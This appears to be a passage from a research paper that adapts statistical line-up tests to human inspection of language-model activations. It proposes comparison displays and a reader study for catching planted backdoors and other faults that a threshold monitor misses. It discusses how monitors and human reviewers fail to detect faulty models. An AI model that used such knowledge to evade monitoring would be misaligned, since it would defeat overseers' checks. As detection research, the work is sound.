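RESET, a test for non-linearity, lost much of its power when the planted curve had a complicated shape. The test adds the square, cube and fourth power of the predictions to the model and checks whether they explain any of the remaining error. A curve built from powers up to four can turn at most three times. One of the planted curves looked like three U's in a row, which requires five turns, so the test could not fit it well. Raising the highest power to six fixed this without making the test worse on simpler curves, but an analyst has to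 know to make that change. People needed no such adjustment, although they also found this shape harder to see than a single U.

Contaminated data can also make a test miss a real pattern. In *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2013), people performed about as well as standard tests overall, and better when the pattern was strong. According to Li and colleagues, people did far better than the test when the researchers contaminated the data in a way that broke the test's assumptions. A standard test compares a slope with the amount of noise, so a few stray points can inflate its estimate of the noise and hide a slope that most of the points clearly show. A viewer can see both the slope and the stray points. But the researchers had deliberately used the test where it doesn't work, and a test designed to resist stray points might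 have done much better.

People sometimes outperform statistical tests even when the data are not contaminated. In *Variations of Q-Q Plots*, Loy, Follett and Hofmann (2015) had 674 people look for samples that did not follow a bell curve, and reported that line-ups were more powerful than the traditional tests. Neither people nor tests are always more sensitive, so a result for one kind of plot and test is a poor guide to how people would compare with a monitor on activations.

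A program can also judge the plots instead of a person. Li, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, trained an image-recognition network to estimate from a picture of the residuals how far they depart from those of a correct model. It was more sensitive than people but less so than the standard tests. The same paper shows why any judge needs suitable comparison plots. In one example, the model was correct, but the lopsided distribution of the inputs gave the residual plot a clear triangular shape, and a standard test flagged it for unequal variance. In a line-up based on the same inputs, the other 19 plots would tend to have the same triangle.

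### Why the comparison plots decide the answer

A line-up can show only that the real plot differs from the 19 comparison plots, so what the result means depends on how the researcher made those plots. Loy, Follett and Hofmann showed this by putting the same data into two line-ups. In one, the comparison plots came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and all 33 viewers picked the real plot. In the other, they came from a bell curve with the same spread as the data, and only 3 of 27 viewers picked it. The data clearly did not follow the first curve, but the second line-up gave no good evidence against the second curve.

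For the London schools, Loy, Hofmann and Cook first generated the comparison plots from a model in which the relationship between the scores was the same at every school. They then used a model that let the relationship vary between schools, and its plots were so much like the real one that none of 64 new viewers picked the real plot.

An example closer to research on activations comes from biologists who measured gene activity in the brains of four groups of wasps and found a two-dimensional view that clearly separated the groups. *Data Visualization* (Cook, 2015) discusses a version with 40 measurements on each of 48 wasps. When researchers assigned the wasps to groups at random and searched again for the best view, the groups separated just as well, so the original separation was not evidence that the groups differed. With so many measurements and so few wasps, some view will separate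 almost any groups. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (Mason, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) cites this line-up as a case where noise itself makes an interesting pattern.

Activations make this problem worse. If a layer has 4,096 activations and a researcher has 1,000 inputs, some direction will almost always perfectly separate any two groups of those inputs, even random ones. A plot along that direction shows a clear separation even when the labels are meaningless. The comparison plots must therefore repeat the search for the best direction, not just the final plotting step.

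### A proposed line-up for activations

The rest of this section proposes designs for future experiments. To build a line-up from activations, a researcher would have to choose among at least four sources of comparison displays:

| Source of the other 19 displays | What picking the real one would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model with random weights | The pattern depends on training | Whether healthy trained models have it too |
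| The same activations with shuffled labels | The activations differ between the labeled groups | Whether the model uses the difference |
| Healthy models trained from other random starts | The model differs from what normal training produces | Whether the difference is harmful |
| The same model on matched normal inputs | The model processes the suspicious inputs unusually | Whether the inputs differ in some harmless way |

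Comparing a trained model with randomly weighted ones is a useful control because many features of untrained networks look meaningful. But a healthy trained model would also differ from random ones, so this comparison can't show that a model is faulty. Shuffling the labels has a similar limitation, since a healthy model's activations differ between many kinds of input.

Healthy models trained from different random starts are a better comparison when looking for a fault in the whole model. Denain and Steinhardt used 12 such networks to calibrate their formula. Training 19 large language models for one line-up would be far too expensive, but repeating only a short final stage of training might be affordable, and would test for faults introduced in that stage. Separately trained networks also arrange their units differently, so the display must not depend on the order of the units.

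Matched inputs are the most practical choice when the suspicion concerns particular inputs. A researcher who suspects that a model has learned to favor one company could plot the model's activations for 200 prompts that mention the company, then make 19 more plots from the same prompts, each with a different similar company's name substituted. If viewers who don't know which company is suspected pick out the original plot, the model processes that company's name unusually. The cause could still be harmless, for example if the name is also an everyday word.

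The way a researcher chooses a suspicious display can also make the line-up unfair. Suppose a researcher searches 1,000 displays of a healthy model, takes the strangest and hides it among 19 others chosen at random. If all the displays vary in the same way, the strangest of the 1,000 will also be the strangest of the 20 about 98% of the time (1,000/1,019). For a fair comparison, each of the other 19 would also have to be the strangest of its own 1,000. Alternatively, the researcher could redraw the suspicious display from fresh inputs. This would remove accidents of the first sample, but the display might still look strange because even a healthy model may have one truly odd feature in 1,000.

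Line-ups are better suited to checking cases that a monitor has already flagged than to screening for rare faults. If 1 case in 10,000 is faulty and line-ups catch 95% of faults, only about 1 alarm in 13 would be real, even if each alarm required 3 of 5 independent viewers to pick the real display. If viewers failed to pick it, that would not show that the model is free of faults. In the London example, 62 of 73 viewers missed a pattern that a standard test detected with a p-value below 0.0001.

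### A proposed study of readers' skill

A line-up tests one display. Researchers need a reader study with many cases of known status to find out whether people catch faults that a threshold rule misses.

**Cases.** Each case would show one model's activations on a fixed set of inputs. Some of the models would have a planted fault. The fault should differ from case to case, because 100 displays of the same backdoor would test only how well people spot that backdoor. The healthy models need the same amount of extra training on harmless material. Otherwise readers and monitors could succeed by detecting that a model had been retrained.

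The people reading the displays should not know which models are faulty, how many there are, or what score the monitor gave. Nobody who planted the faults or designed the displays should be a reader. Readers should first practice on separate cases with known answers. Repetition alone may not improve their accuracy, since Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, found that people became faster over ten line-ups but no more accurate. They also found large differences in individual skill, so a study with only one or two readers could be misleading.

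**Rarity.** If 1 in 10,000 cases is faulty, a study would need a million cases to include 100 faults. At 1 in 50, it would need 5,000, which would take each reader about 28 hours at 20 seconds per case. Researchers could also have the readers judge a set in which half the cases are faulty. If the readers miss a larger share of the faults in the 1-in-50 set, as radiologists did when cancer was rare, they would probably do even worse on real faults.

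Readers would rate each case from 0 to 100 and say whether they would raise an alarm. *Old Wine in a New Bottle?* (Long and Kay, 2024) shows why a study needs healthy cases as well as faulty ones. The paper reanalyzes an experiment in which half of the line-ups had no odd plot and viewers could answer that they saw no difference. Two viewers were about equally good at telling the two kinds of line-up apart with three of the four color schemes, but one was much more inclined to report a difference. If every line-up had contained an odd plot, that viewer would have looked more skilled.

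Several weeks after the first reading, each reader would judge a sample of the cases again in a new order. This would show how much of the reader's success is repeatable. The check is needed because radiologists' first impressions of the same mammogram often changed.

Suppose a reader flags 3% of the healthy cases. The researchers would set the monitor's threshold to flag 3% as well, then count the faults each caught that the other missed. If the reader alone caught 12 of 50 faults and the monitor alone caught 4, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. With 100 faults and a split of 24 to 8, the figure would be 0.7%. A study with only a few dozen faults could therefore miss even a large human advantage.

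Researchers should choose several scores for the monitor before the test and train an image-recognition program to judge the same displays as the readers. If both the readers and this program beat the monitor, the advantage probably comes from the display, and the program could replace the readers. If, at the same false-alarm rate, the readers also catch faults that the program misses, human judgment is adding something that neither the monitor nor the program captures.
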